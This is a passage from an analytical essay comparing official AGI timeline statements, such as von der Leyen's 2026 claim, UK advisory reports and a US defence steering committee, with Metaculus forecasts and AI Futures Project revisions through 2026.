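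Krishnan did notice when at least one forecaster moved to a later date. Vice President Vance had mentioned AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that when one of the scenario's creators postponed the date, Krishnan was angry at having been misled. But the scenario's date was always much earlier than the Metaculus median, so its postponement was no reason to dismiss a forecast of 2033.

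### The committee that Congress ordered

Congress took AGI more seriously than the advisers did, at least on paper. On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) that would have required the secretary of defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December, negotiators from the two chambers had put a version of it into the annual defence bill and renamed the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) kept "artificial general intelligence" in its headline.

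The new name is vaguer, but the duties in section 1535 still cover AGI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must study the technologies that might lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain, and how commanders could override an AI system. The text in AGORA also requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report. The public may therefore be able to read an official American assessment of where the technology is heading, perhaps with dates.

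If so, it will come late. The report is due on 31 January 2027, more than three years after the Metaculus median came within about a decade. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the department had met the April deadline for setting it up, though the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on it in March. Basumallik et al. worry that busy senior officials will hand the work to subordinates, who will write whatever satisfies Congress and leave the hard questions for later.

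Procedure causes much of this delay. The report is due 18 months to the day after Rounds introduced his bill. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024, nearly seven months later. The median moved so fast in 2025 that an institution could copy it on the first day of an inquiry and still publish a figure that forecasters had dropped. A lag of about a year is therefore weak evidence that officials disbelieved a forecast, because they may have accepted it and taken a year to publish it.

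### The administration's change of tone in 2026

The Trump administration became much more worried about advanced AI in 2026. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to attack computer systems that officials saw it as a threat to national security. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed the company's plan to give about 120 companies access to it instead of about 50. This fits the idea of slow officials better than anything in the two action plans. The government changed its mind about safety only after a model had shown what it could do, although forecasters had expected increasingly capable AI for years. But the officials were reacting to a hacking threat, which doesn't show when they expected AGI.

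On 29 September 2026 the administration issued an executive order and an agreement with AI companies, both using the term "Super Intelligence". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them. Readers might naturally take the term as a sign that the American government had caught up with the forecasters, or even overtaken them, only 13 months after Sacks called AGI overhyped.

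The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the term is not a sign of a growing belief in AGI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. An ordinary spam filter could now qualify. When Sunak used the term in 2023, he meant an AI that humanity might lose control of. Readers looking for such a belief in American documents will have to ignore the new name and look at what officials expect the systems to do.

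## The view that officials borrowed their numbers

Officials rarely explain where they got a date for AGI. The European Commission had to do so in 2025, after an Irish campaign group asked for the basis for a prediction by its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission named three technology executives and one professor. Critics concluded that she had presented company marketing as an official forecast, and that other politicians were just as susceptible to it. If they are right, an official date for AGI mostly reflects what companies were telling governments at the time.

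### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen first attributed the idea to others. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), given in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time". She did not say who they were, and little else in the speech depended on their prediction. She spent most of it arguing that Europe should lead in applying AI to industry. She also announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, which she could have justified with the models already on sale.

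Three months later, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May, von der Leyen (2025) said that during the negotiations over the EU's current long-term budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The wording and the date had hardly changed since Paris, as "within a year's time" had meant by February 2026 and "next year" meant some time in 2026. But she now said "we" instead of "some", so she was making a prediction as the head of an EU institution rather than reporting what others expected.

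She used the example to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its budget in advance, and the provisions for moving money were worth less than 4% of the total. AI and natural disasters were among her examples of how much could change after governments had fixed the sums. The argument works whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2032, since both are long before 2050. But the earlier date sounds better, so a speechwriter choosing among several forecasts had a reason to pick the most dramatic.

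### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) formally requested the documents behind the statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It replied that its expectation rested on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named four experts: Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia; Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission also supplied the quotations it had relied on.

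The critics' letter mentions the three executives but leaves out Bengio, who does not run an AI company. Including him weakens the charge that the Commission consulted only people selling AI. It adds little support for the 2026 date, though, because a list of four names does not show that all four expected the same thing in the same year. The Commission could have taken the date from just one of them.

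Amodei is the most likely source of von der Leyen's 2026 date. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If her date came from that essay, both qualifications were dropped, and she gave the early end of a wide range as the date the Commission expected.

In a complaint about transparency on 14 November 2025, the ICCL told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson answered that staff had their own GPT tool and used AI in their daily work, always with human oversight.

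The link may not show where the date came from, because the Commission drew up its reply months after the speech. If an official asked ChatGPT that autumn to find support for what von der Leyen had said in May, the result would show who agreed with her, not whom her speechwriters had read. But an official might equally have used ChatGPT before the speech, or only to find the address of an article the speechwriters already had. The Paris speech is better evidence, because von der Leyen attributed the expectation to other people in February, before anybody had asked her to justify it. It is therefore fairly certain that she borrowed the date, and a little less certain whom she borrowed it from.

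### The scientists' letter and the Commission's defence

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. Seventy-three scientists from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America had signed it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of von der Leyen's critics. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology among the signatories' fields.

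A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the letter's main paragraphs. The signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said that neither empirical evidence nor formal proof supported them. They said the president was damaging Europe's reputation for reliable science and feeding a speculative bubble by repeating such remarks without checking them. They also worried about the Commission's staff, who have to judge AI companies' claims when regulating those companies and buying from them.

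Their complaint about procedure is hard to answer, whatever one thinks about AGI. Von der Leyen presented a view as the Commission's own when the Commission had taken it largely from people who stood to profit from it, and the public learned this only because a campaign group asked.

The letter is weaker on whether the statement was wrong. People with a stake in a claim are sometimes right, so their stake is a reason to give the claim less weight, not to assume it is false. The letter also asks for formal proof, which no forecast of a technology can provide, including the signatories' own view that human reasoning is not close. There was some evidence of rapid progress. Two months before the budget speech, METR had published its measurements of the tasks AI agents could complete. Whether anyone should have extrapolated from those measurements to human reasoning is debatable, but that has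 to be judged on the evidence rather than the executives' motives.

Much of the argument concerned a stronger claim than the one von der Leyen had made. She said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary said that AI would reach it, and Combs's headline was about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Admirers also exaggerated her claim. A post on the online forum LessWrong, titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI by …*, likewise changed "approach" to reaching human level, although a reader replied that her remark was better read more modestly, as a sign that she had moved towards earlier dates because of what experts were saying.

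A Commission spokesperson defended the President's comment to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, saying the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson said that planning should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years earlier, and that "responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios" (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

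The spokesperson was right about the word "approach" and that some older forecasts were out of date. The appeal to scenarios is less convincing, because von der Leyen named one expectation and one year rather than describing several possible futures and proposing a budget that would cope with all of them. The defence would have fitted her words if she had said that AI might approach human reasoning as early as 2026, or that some people thought so, and she would then have repeated the sentence she used in Paris.

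Shrishak and Birhane think the borrowing went well beyond one speech. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which officials wrote that they expected the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticise Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpassed people in intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. These examples suggest that officials had picked up the industry's vocabulary, but they can't show that officials borrowed a date, because neither example includes one.

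Shrishak and Birhane add that such speculation costs taxpayers money. They mention the Commission's in-house chatbot, which the Commission expects to cost about €7 million over three years, but an office might buy a chatbot to draft letters without any belief about AGI. The budget speech supports their argument better, because in it the president used the date to make a case about public money.

### Where 2050 came from

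Almost all critics of the statement objected to the 2026 date. But the contrast with 2050 made the statement striking, and the origin of that earlier estimate is more obscure. Neither the speech nor the published accounts of the disclosure give a source for it, or show that anyone negotiating the budget in 2019 and 2020 had a view about when AI would reason like a person.

The 2050 figure has at least two plausible sources, an expert survey and Metaculus. The British government's Office for Science reported in 2023 that surveys carried out between 2011 and 2022 had placed the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068, a range that includes 2050. One survey it cited, conducted by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom among participants at an Oxford conference in 2011, had a median of exactly 2050. The Metaculus median on the general AI question was also once around the middle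 of the century, but that question opened only in 2020, when the budget negotiations were well advanced. Or perhaps nobody looked anything up, since "around 2050" is what many people would say if they vaguely remembered that experts thought human-level AI was decades away.

If the year did come from a survey, the contrast was misleading. Survey respondents estimated when AI would *reach* human level, whereas von der Leyen spoke of AI *approaching* human reasoning, which must happen earlier. The contrast also compared a survey median, which is the middle of a range of opinion, with 2026, the early end of Amodei's range. This makes opinion appear to have moved further than it has.

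A fairer comparison would use the same kind of number for the earlier and later forecasts. The Metaculus median moved from roughly 2050 to April 2030 by February 2025, a change of about 20 years, so on that evidence the Commission was right that older forecasts had become obsolete. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task, barely earlier than 2050. Von der Leyen's "we thought" and "now we expect" fit the Metaculus forecasts much better than the researchers' forecasts, though nothing in the accounts of the disclosure indicates that her staff had looked at either.

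### Whom the British government asked

The Government Office for Science, which gives British ministers scientific advice, approached the same question very differently in 2023. Between April and September it consulted more than 50 experts and read widely for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which was published the day before Rishi Sunak's speech on AI. A companion report on scenarios for 2030 drew on more than 70 experts. The annex's footnotes show where its dates came from.

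The writers cited six surveys as a history of expert opinion, from one that Donald Michie published in 1973 to one that AI Impacts ran in 2022. They warned that the surveys used different questions and definitions, and that some had small or biased samples. On this point they cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised a widely quoted survey result about the danger of extinction. For quantitative forecasts, they cited three works from 2023 that reach different conclusions. Two extrapolate from model performance or the growth of computing power. In the third, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is below 1%. The writers cited an article by Gary Marcus as evidence that researchers disagreed about AGI.

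The document cites two more sources to show that some people expected AGI "much sooner" than the surveyed experts did: an opinion poll by the research firm Public First and a Metaculus question. The footnoted Metaculus question was about "weakly general" AI, an easier achievement than the AGI discussed in the text. This is a small slip in careful work, but it shows how people can apply the forecast date for one event to a different one, even when they cite their sources.

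In this passage, the writers named no company as the source of a date, though they had spoken to people at the companies. Several experts at leading AI laboratories thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years of 2023, or between 2028 and 2033. The estimates of everyone consulted ranged from "2025 to 2070 to never". The writers pointed out that their experts were not a representative sample and that the range showed only how uncertain they were.

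They wrote that many of the experts who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in saying so, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investors and users. They judged it "highly likely", or 80 to 90% on the analysts' scale, that such incentives influenced what people in the industry said in public and in private. European officials could have read this warning 19 months before the budget speech.

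But the UK government's advisers also recognised why one cannot simply ignore the companies. People who build the most advanced models may know more than outsiders about what the next generation will do and when it will appear, and independent experts generally cannot inspect the models. The people who may be best informed therefore also have the strongest motive to exaggerate. Surveying more people inside the companies does not solve the problem, since they all have much the same motive. Asking outsiders as well, and reporting both sets of answers, at least lets readers see how they differ.

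The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for Sunak's summit, presents company forecasts as the companies' own. According to the paper, several leading companies were trying to build AI agents better than human experts at most economically valuable work and believed they might succeed by 2030. The paper also cites surveys of published machine learning researchers, in some of which the median respondent gave human-level AI a chance of more than 10% by 2035, and forecasts from computing trends, some of which gave a similar figure. It adds that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people generally within 20 years.

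This passage attributed its figures carefully, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited it inaccurately in February 2024. The committee gave "greater than 10%" as 10% and described the published researchers as people in the industry. The first change matters because a chance of 45% is also greater than 10%. That change accounts for part of the wide gap between the committee's figure and the Metaculus forecast at the time.

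Wide consultation also produces ranges such as "2025 to 2070 to never", which politicians find hard to use in a speech. Sunak, then prime minister, gave no year in his. A date from a company chief is short, memorable and free. This may explain why the better-sourced British papers had less effect on how politicians talked about AGI than a few remarks by executives.

Two international expert reports followed in 2025. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 adopted no date for AGI and said that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even over the next few months and years. Yoshua Bengio chaired it. He also led the panel behind the following edition, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). In addition, he sat on the AGI panel that reported in 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the UN General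 Assembly, a group of the assembly's former presidents, and was one of eight people who commented on the British discussion paper. Four official or semi-official bodies therefore drew on the same professor, so any agreement among them should not be counted as four separate opinions.

### Tracing each date to its source

Shared wording is a stronger sign of borrowing than a shared date, and a cited source is stronger still, provided that the supposed source came first. The von der Leyen case suggests that a citation supplied months later deserves less weight than one made at the time, because the person supplying it may be looking for support afterwards. It also suggests that a shared date means more when few other people had given it. In May 2025 a great many people were saying "by 2030", so an official who said it could have got it from any of them. Far fewer were saying 2026, so a match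 on that date is stronger evidence of borrowing.

The table shows the results of the test for the texts in this section, with their dates grouped by source: company leaders, forecasting platforms, surveys, a government's own measurements, or unknown.

| Text | Date | Evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, Paris, February 2025 | Within a year | "Some expect", with no names | Unknown, probably company leaders |
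| Von der Leyen, budget speech, May 2025 | 2026 | Same phrase as in Paris; sources named months later | Company leaders, perhaps also Bengio |
| The same speech, earlier expectation | Around 2050 | A date shared with several sources | Unknown |
| AI Continent plan | None | Industry vocabulary | Unknown |
| UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | 2040–2068; 2025 to never | Footnotes and interviews | Surveys, a platform and its own consultation |
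| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | By 2030; over 10% by 2035 | Attributed in the text | Company leaders, surveys and computing trends |
| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | 10% by 2035 | Cites the discussion paper | Surveys, at second hand |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | None | Describes disagreement among experts | Nothing to trace |

None of these dates came from a government's own measurements. This is unsurprising for 2023, when Britain was just setting up an institute to test advanced models. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, came closest to citing any when he said he had relied on trends he watched in office, but he did not say who had measured them.

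Of the texts in the table, only the budget speech adopted a date from company leaders as an official expectation. The British writers reported a similar date without adopting it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the critics made. One very senior official borrowed a number from the industry, while officials elsewhere who consulted more widely mostly did not settle on a single number.

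### Forecasters borrow too

Forecasters did not reach their dates entirely independently, although comparing those dates with official ones assumes that they did. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward, panellists who gave high odds often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The panellists were chosen for their expertise or forecasting record, and a solution to a mathematical problem is much easier to define than AGI. If they relied on an executive for that question, they probably did so for vaguer ones too.

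A forecaster can reasonably borrow from an executive's remark, because the executive may have seen results that nobody outside the company knows about. But other people are mistaken if they then treat the executive's and the forecaster's estimates as independent evidence.

Suppose an official gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company's chief executive then says publicly that it will. The official thinks the chief executive would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not, so the official multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the estimate from 30% to 39%. The increase is modest because the official allows for the chief executive's interest in making the claim. A forecasting panel then moves towards 2030 because of the same remark. The official does not know why the panel moved, counts it as fresh evidence of the same strength, and goes up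 to 49%. If a second government that heard the same chief executive then announces that it expects AGI by 2030, and the official counts that in the same way, the estimate reaches 59%, almost double the original, because of one remark.

The influence can also return to where it started. The LessWrong post about von der Leyen appeared long before the Commission named its sources, and the reader who replied assumed that she was following "what experts say". A forecaster who read the exchange that summer could reasonably have taken the speech as a sign that well-briefed officials in Brussels expected human-level AI soon, and moved their forecast to an earlier date. A company could then cite the forecasters as independent confirmation of what its own chief executive had said first.

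Disagreement between officials and forecasters is therefore more informative than agreement, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A group that merely echoed Amodei would have had a median close to 2026. The Metaculus community may have read the same interviews as von der Leyen's staff, but its median on the general AI question was never that early, and it moved further from the executives' dates between February and October 2025.

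## How official dates compare with the forecasting platforms

Between 2023 and 2025, few officials gave a date for AGI. Whether their dates were earlier than Metaculus forecasts depends on the question and month used for comparison. Ben Buchanan's date of January 2029 was 14 months before the early 2025 median on the general AI question, but two years after the median on the weakly general AI question. Ursula von der Leyen's date of 2026 was more than three years before the general AI median and within a few months of the weakly general AI median.

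### How Metaculus forms a median

A forecaster on one of these questions draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. To combine the curves, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights forecast number *n* in proportion to e^√*n*, so newer forecasts count more. The community median is the date by which the combined curve places 50% of the probability.

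The weighting strongly favors recent forecasts. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, about as many as the general AI question had in late 2026, the newest 100 forecasts hold roughly 70% of the weight. About 44 people (the square root of 1,900) can move the median substantially by forecasting or updating.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes at the end of 2199, so that period is about 18 years and the default rule has not yet affected it. The median is closer to a rolling poll of the most recently active forecasters than to the settled view of 1,900 people. It responds quickly to news, and a burst of new forecasters can easily shift it.

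### What the two questions ask

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in January 2020. The text, which also appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- pass a Turing test at the standard of the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
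- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

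The general AI question followed in August 2020. Its tests are ones that at least some people can pass, and Metaculus again requires a single system to pass all four:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to unmask the machine;
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
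- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- correct first attempts at 90% or more of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tests.

A bundle of separate programs would not count under either question. The system has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or to report its progress while playing the game or building the car. The event counts as happening on the day somebody publicly describes the system, even if judges decide only later that it qualified.

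### The medians since 2020

Archived copies of the question pages preserve the medians for some dates, and articles and forum posts of the time record others. The weakly general median began at about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A commenter on the forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recalled that it had dropped to 2032 by August 2020 and climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. The post doesn't name the question, but it describes a six-year fall to 2036 in April 2022, and The Decoder gives 2042 as the weakly general median at about that time, so the question is almost certainly the same.

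The median forecast for general AI was mid-2057 in spring 2022. By 31 October it was 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and in spring 2023 The Decoder reported that it was October 2031. The release of ChatGPT can't explain most of this 26-year fall, because the median had already fallen by 17 years when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The median was also changing from week to week. On 24 March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put general AI about ten years away, which would be 2033.

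The table gives medians, with quartiles in brackets where a copy of the page includes them. The February and March 2026 values come from copies in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and a Longterm Wiki page saved 17 days later.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
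| Spring 2022 | 2042, then 2036 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| About January 2025 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | – |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | – |
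| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus's weakly general question was 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. Forecasters were giving at least a one-in-four chance that somebody had already announced a system that judges would later accept. The rule about dates allows a past date, though some of the probability may also come from old forecasts that people never updated.

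### The gaps

The next table compares each dated official statement with the nearest recorded medians. "Earlier" means that the official's date came before the forecasters'.

| Statement | Implied date | Against the general AI median | Against the weakly general median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023, reporting companies' hopes | By 2030 | 1 to 2 years earlier | 4 to 5 years later |
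| UK Annex A, October 2023, reporting some laboratory experts | 2028 to 2033 | Range includes the median | 2 to 7 years later |
| House of Lords committee, February 2024, reporting surveys | 10% by 2035 | Later: forecasters gave over 50% | Later |
| Clifford's action plan, January 2025, on AI's effects | By 2029 | Up to 15 months earlier | 2 to 3 years later |
| Von der Leyen, February 2025, reporting others | By February 2026 | 4 years earlier | 10 months earlier |
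| Buchanan, March 2025, out of office | By January 2029 | 14 months earlier | 2 years later |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | By the end of 2026 | 3 to 6 years earlier | Between 3 weeks later and 4 months earlier |

Only the last two rows contain speakers' own predictions of a capability. Clifford gave a date for AI's effects, so his forecast is more ambitious than the small gap suggests, though he never mentioned AGI.

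Sunak's 2023 speech, Sacks's and Krishnan's posts of August 2025 and section 1535 of the defence act have no row in the table because none gave a date. The US-China commission's proposal for a crash programme also gave no date, but Metaculus has a separate question on when a government will launch a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI. In October 2026, almost two years after the commission reported, the median forecast from 91 forecasters was February 2028. They also gave only an 11% chance that the group that first develops AGI will be part of a government project.

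### What chance forecasters gave each date

A gap in years can mislead when the forecast is wide, so it is more informative to work out the probability that forecasters gave to the event by the official's date. If *d* is that date, *Q* the lower quartile and *M* the median, a straight line between the two points gives

*P*(by *d*) = 25% + 25% × (*d* − *Q*) / (*M* − *Q*).

The right forecast to compare with Buchanan's statement is the one Metaculus showed on 22 February 2025, ten days before the interview came out. Its lower quartile was 10 October 2026 and its median was 4 April 2030, 1,272 days later. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, 833 days after the lower quartile, so the formula gives a probability of 25% + 25% × 833/1,272, or about 41%, by that date. The same method gives between 28% and 35% for Ezra Klein's "two- to three-year time frame".

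These figures are probably a few percentage points too low. A straight line spreads probability evenly between the lower quartile and the median, but the February forecast gives later years less probability. It averages about 15 percentage points a year before the lower quartile, 7 a year between the lower quartile and the median, and 3 a year after the median. The yearly probability most likely also falls between the lower quartile and the median, so more of the 25 points in that period would come early.

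The community therefore gave Buchanan's date a more than 40% chance, for a stricter event than the one he predicted. The forecasting question required robots to assemble model cars, while Buchanan expected "something like" AGI. On this evidence, it is hard to say that he expected AGI sooner than the forecasters did. Klein, a journalist, was bolder, but forecasters still gave his later date a better than one-in-three chance.

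### Von der Leyen and the choice of question

The two questions give opposite verdicts on von der Leyen's prediction of May 2025, whose deadline was the end of 2026.

In the Metaculus page saved around January 2025, the median date for weakly general AI was 11 December 2026, which implies a slightly over 50% chance of arrival by the end of that year. By 18 July, the lower quartile was 28 December 2025 and the median was 2 May 2027, which implies about a 44% chance of arrival by the end of 2026. Her speech came between January and July, when a typical Metaculus forecaster would have given her prediction roughly even odds.

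In February 2025, forecasters on the general AI question put the probability of arrival by the end of 2026 at about 27%. By October the lower quartile had moved to 2028, which put that probability well under 25%. A date before the lower quartile counts as strong evidence that an official was running ahead of the forecast. Von der Leyen's date meets that standard against the October forecast but not the February one. There is no recorded forecast from May to show which comparison is more accurate.

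The weakly general question fits her words better because she was talking about reasoning. Its four tests all involve language, mathematics or exploring an unfamiliar game, while the general AI question also requires assembling the Ferrari model, which mainly tests dexterity. Forecasters would presumably have given her claim a probability above 44%, since she said only that AI would *approach* human reasoning. Critics and admirers often assumed that she had promised human-level AI in 2026, which would have been years earlier than the community forecast.

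Shortly before her deadline, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 32% chance that weakly general AI would exist by the end of the year, mostly because they thought a qualifying system might already exist. Their forecast date was 26 October 2026.

The choice of question matters for Buchanan too, since his date was earlier than the median for the general AI question and later than the median for the weakly general one. A critic could therefore quote Metaculus accurately to argue either that officials were reckless or that they were slow.

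### How far the yardstick moved

The general AI median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and, according to Metaculus, 15 April 2030 in December 2026. Between those months, the median moved out to June 2033 and then came back.

How plausible an official's date looks depends on when it is compared with the forecasts. Forecasters gave Buchanan's date of January 2029 a 41% chance in February 2025, 26% that October and 33% in October 2026. A critic writing in autumn 2025 could have called his date barely inside the plausible range, though his statement had not changed.

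A consistent forecaster should expect to move their dates somewhat later if AGI does not arrive. In February 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of AGI before October 2026. Suppose a forecaster held the same view and, by October 2026, had learned only that AGI had not appeared. The first 25% of the probability would be ruled out, and the new median would be halfway through the remaining 75%, at the original forecast's 62.5% point. Linear interpolation between the original median and upper quartile puts that point at about April 2034.

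The actual median in October 2026 was November 2030. This was seven months later than the previous median, but more than three years earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it, so forecasters had become more optimistic. The passage of time also explains up to half of the move from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. The rest must have another cause, such as disappointment with that year's models.

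In 2025 the community's forecast moved later and also became less certain. The distance between its quartiles grew from about 11 years in February 2025 to 17 years that October, then fell to under 9 years by October 2026.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

A few forecasters explain why their forecasts changed, which the anonymous Metaculus crowd does not do. The AI Futures Project is the research group that published AI 2027, the scenario Vice President Vance mentioned. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition sets a higher bar for mental work than either Metaculus question but includes no robotics test. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts of two of its authors, Eli Lifland and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo.

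| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July – August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The scenario, published in April 2025, presented 2027 as the most likely single year (the *mode*), but neither author's median was 2027 at the time. The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, which made the postponement look bigger than it was. The delay that angered Krishnan in August 2025 appears to have been Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to the end of 2029.

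Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025, as the Metaculus community did, and then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the shift to earlier dates mainly to AI agents' progress at programming. They had thought the length of coding task that agents could manage was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought necessary for full automation of coding from three years to one.

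In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method that does not depend on task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028.

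His overall median for that milestone was somewhat earlier, November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070, so even people who use the same model and publish on the same blog can differ greatly about the tail.

Less than three months later, they revised all their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest single cause of the revision was METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress.

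They used several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs that matched the acceleration METR had reported. Those runs had a median of February 2027. This figure deserves the least weight because it comes from the model's least typical runs. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm answer.

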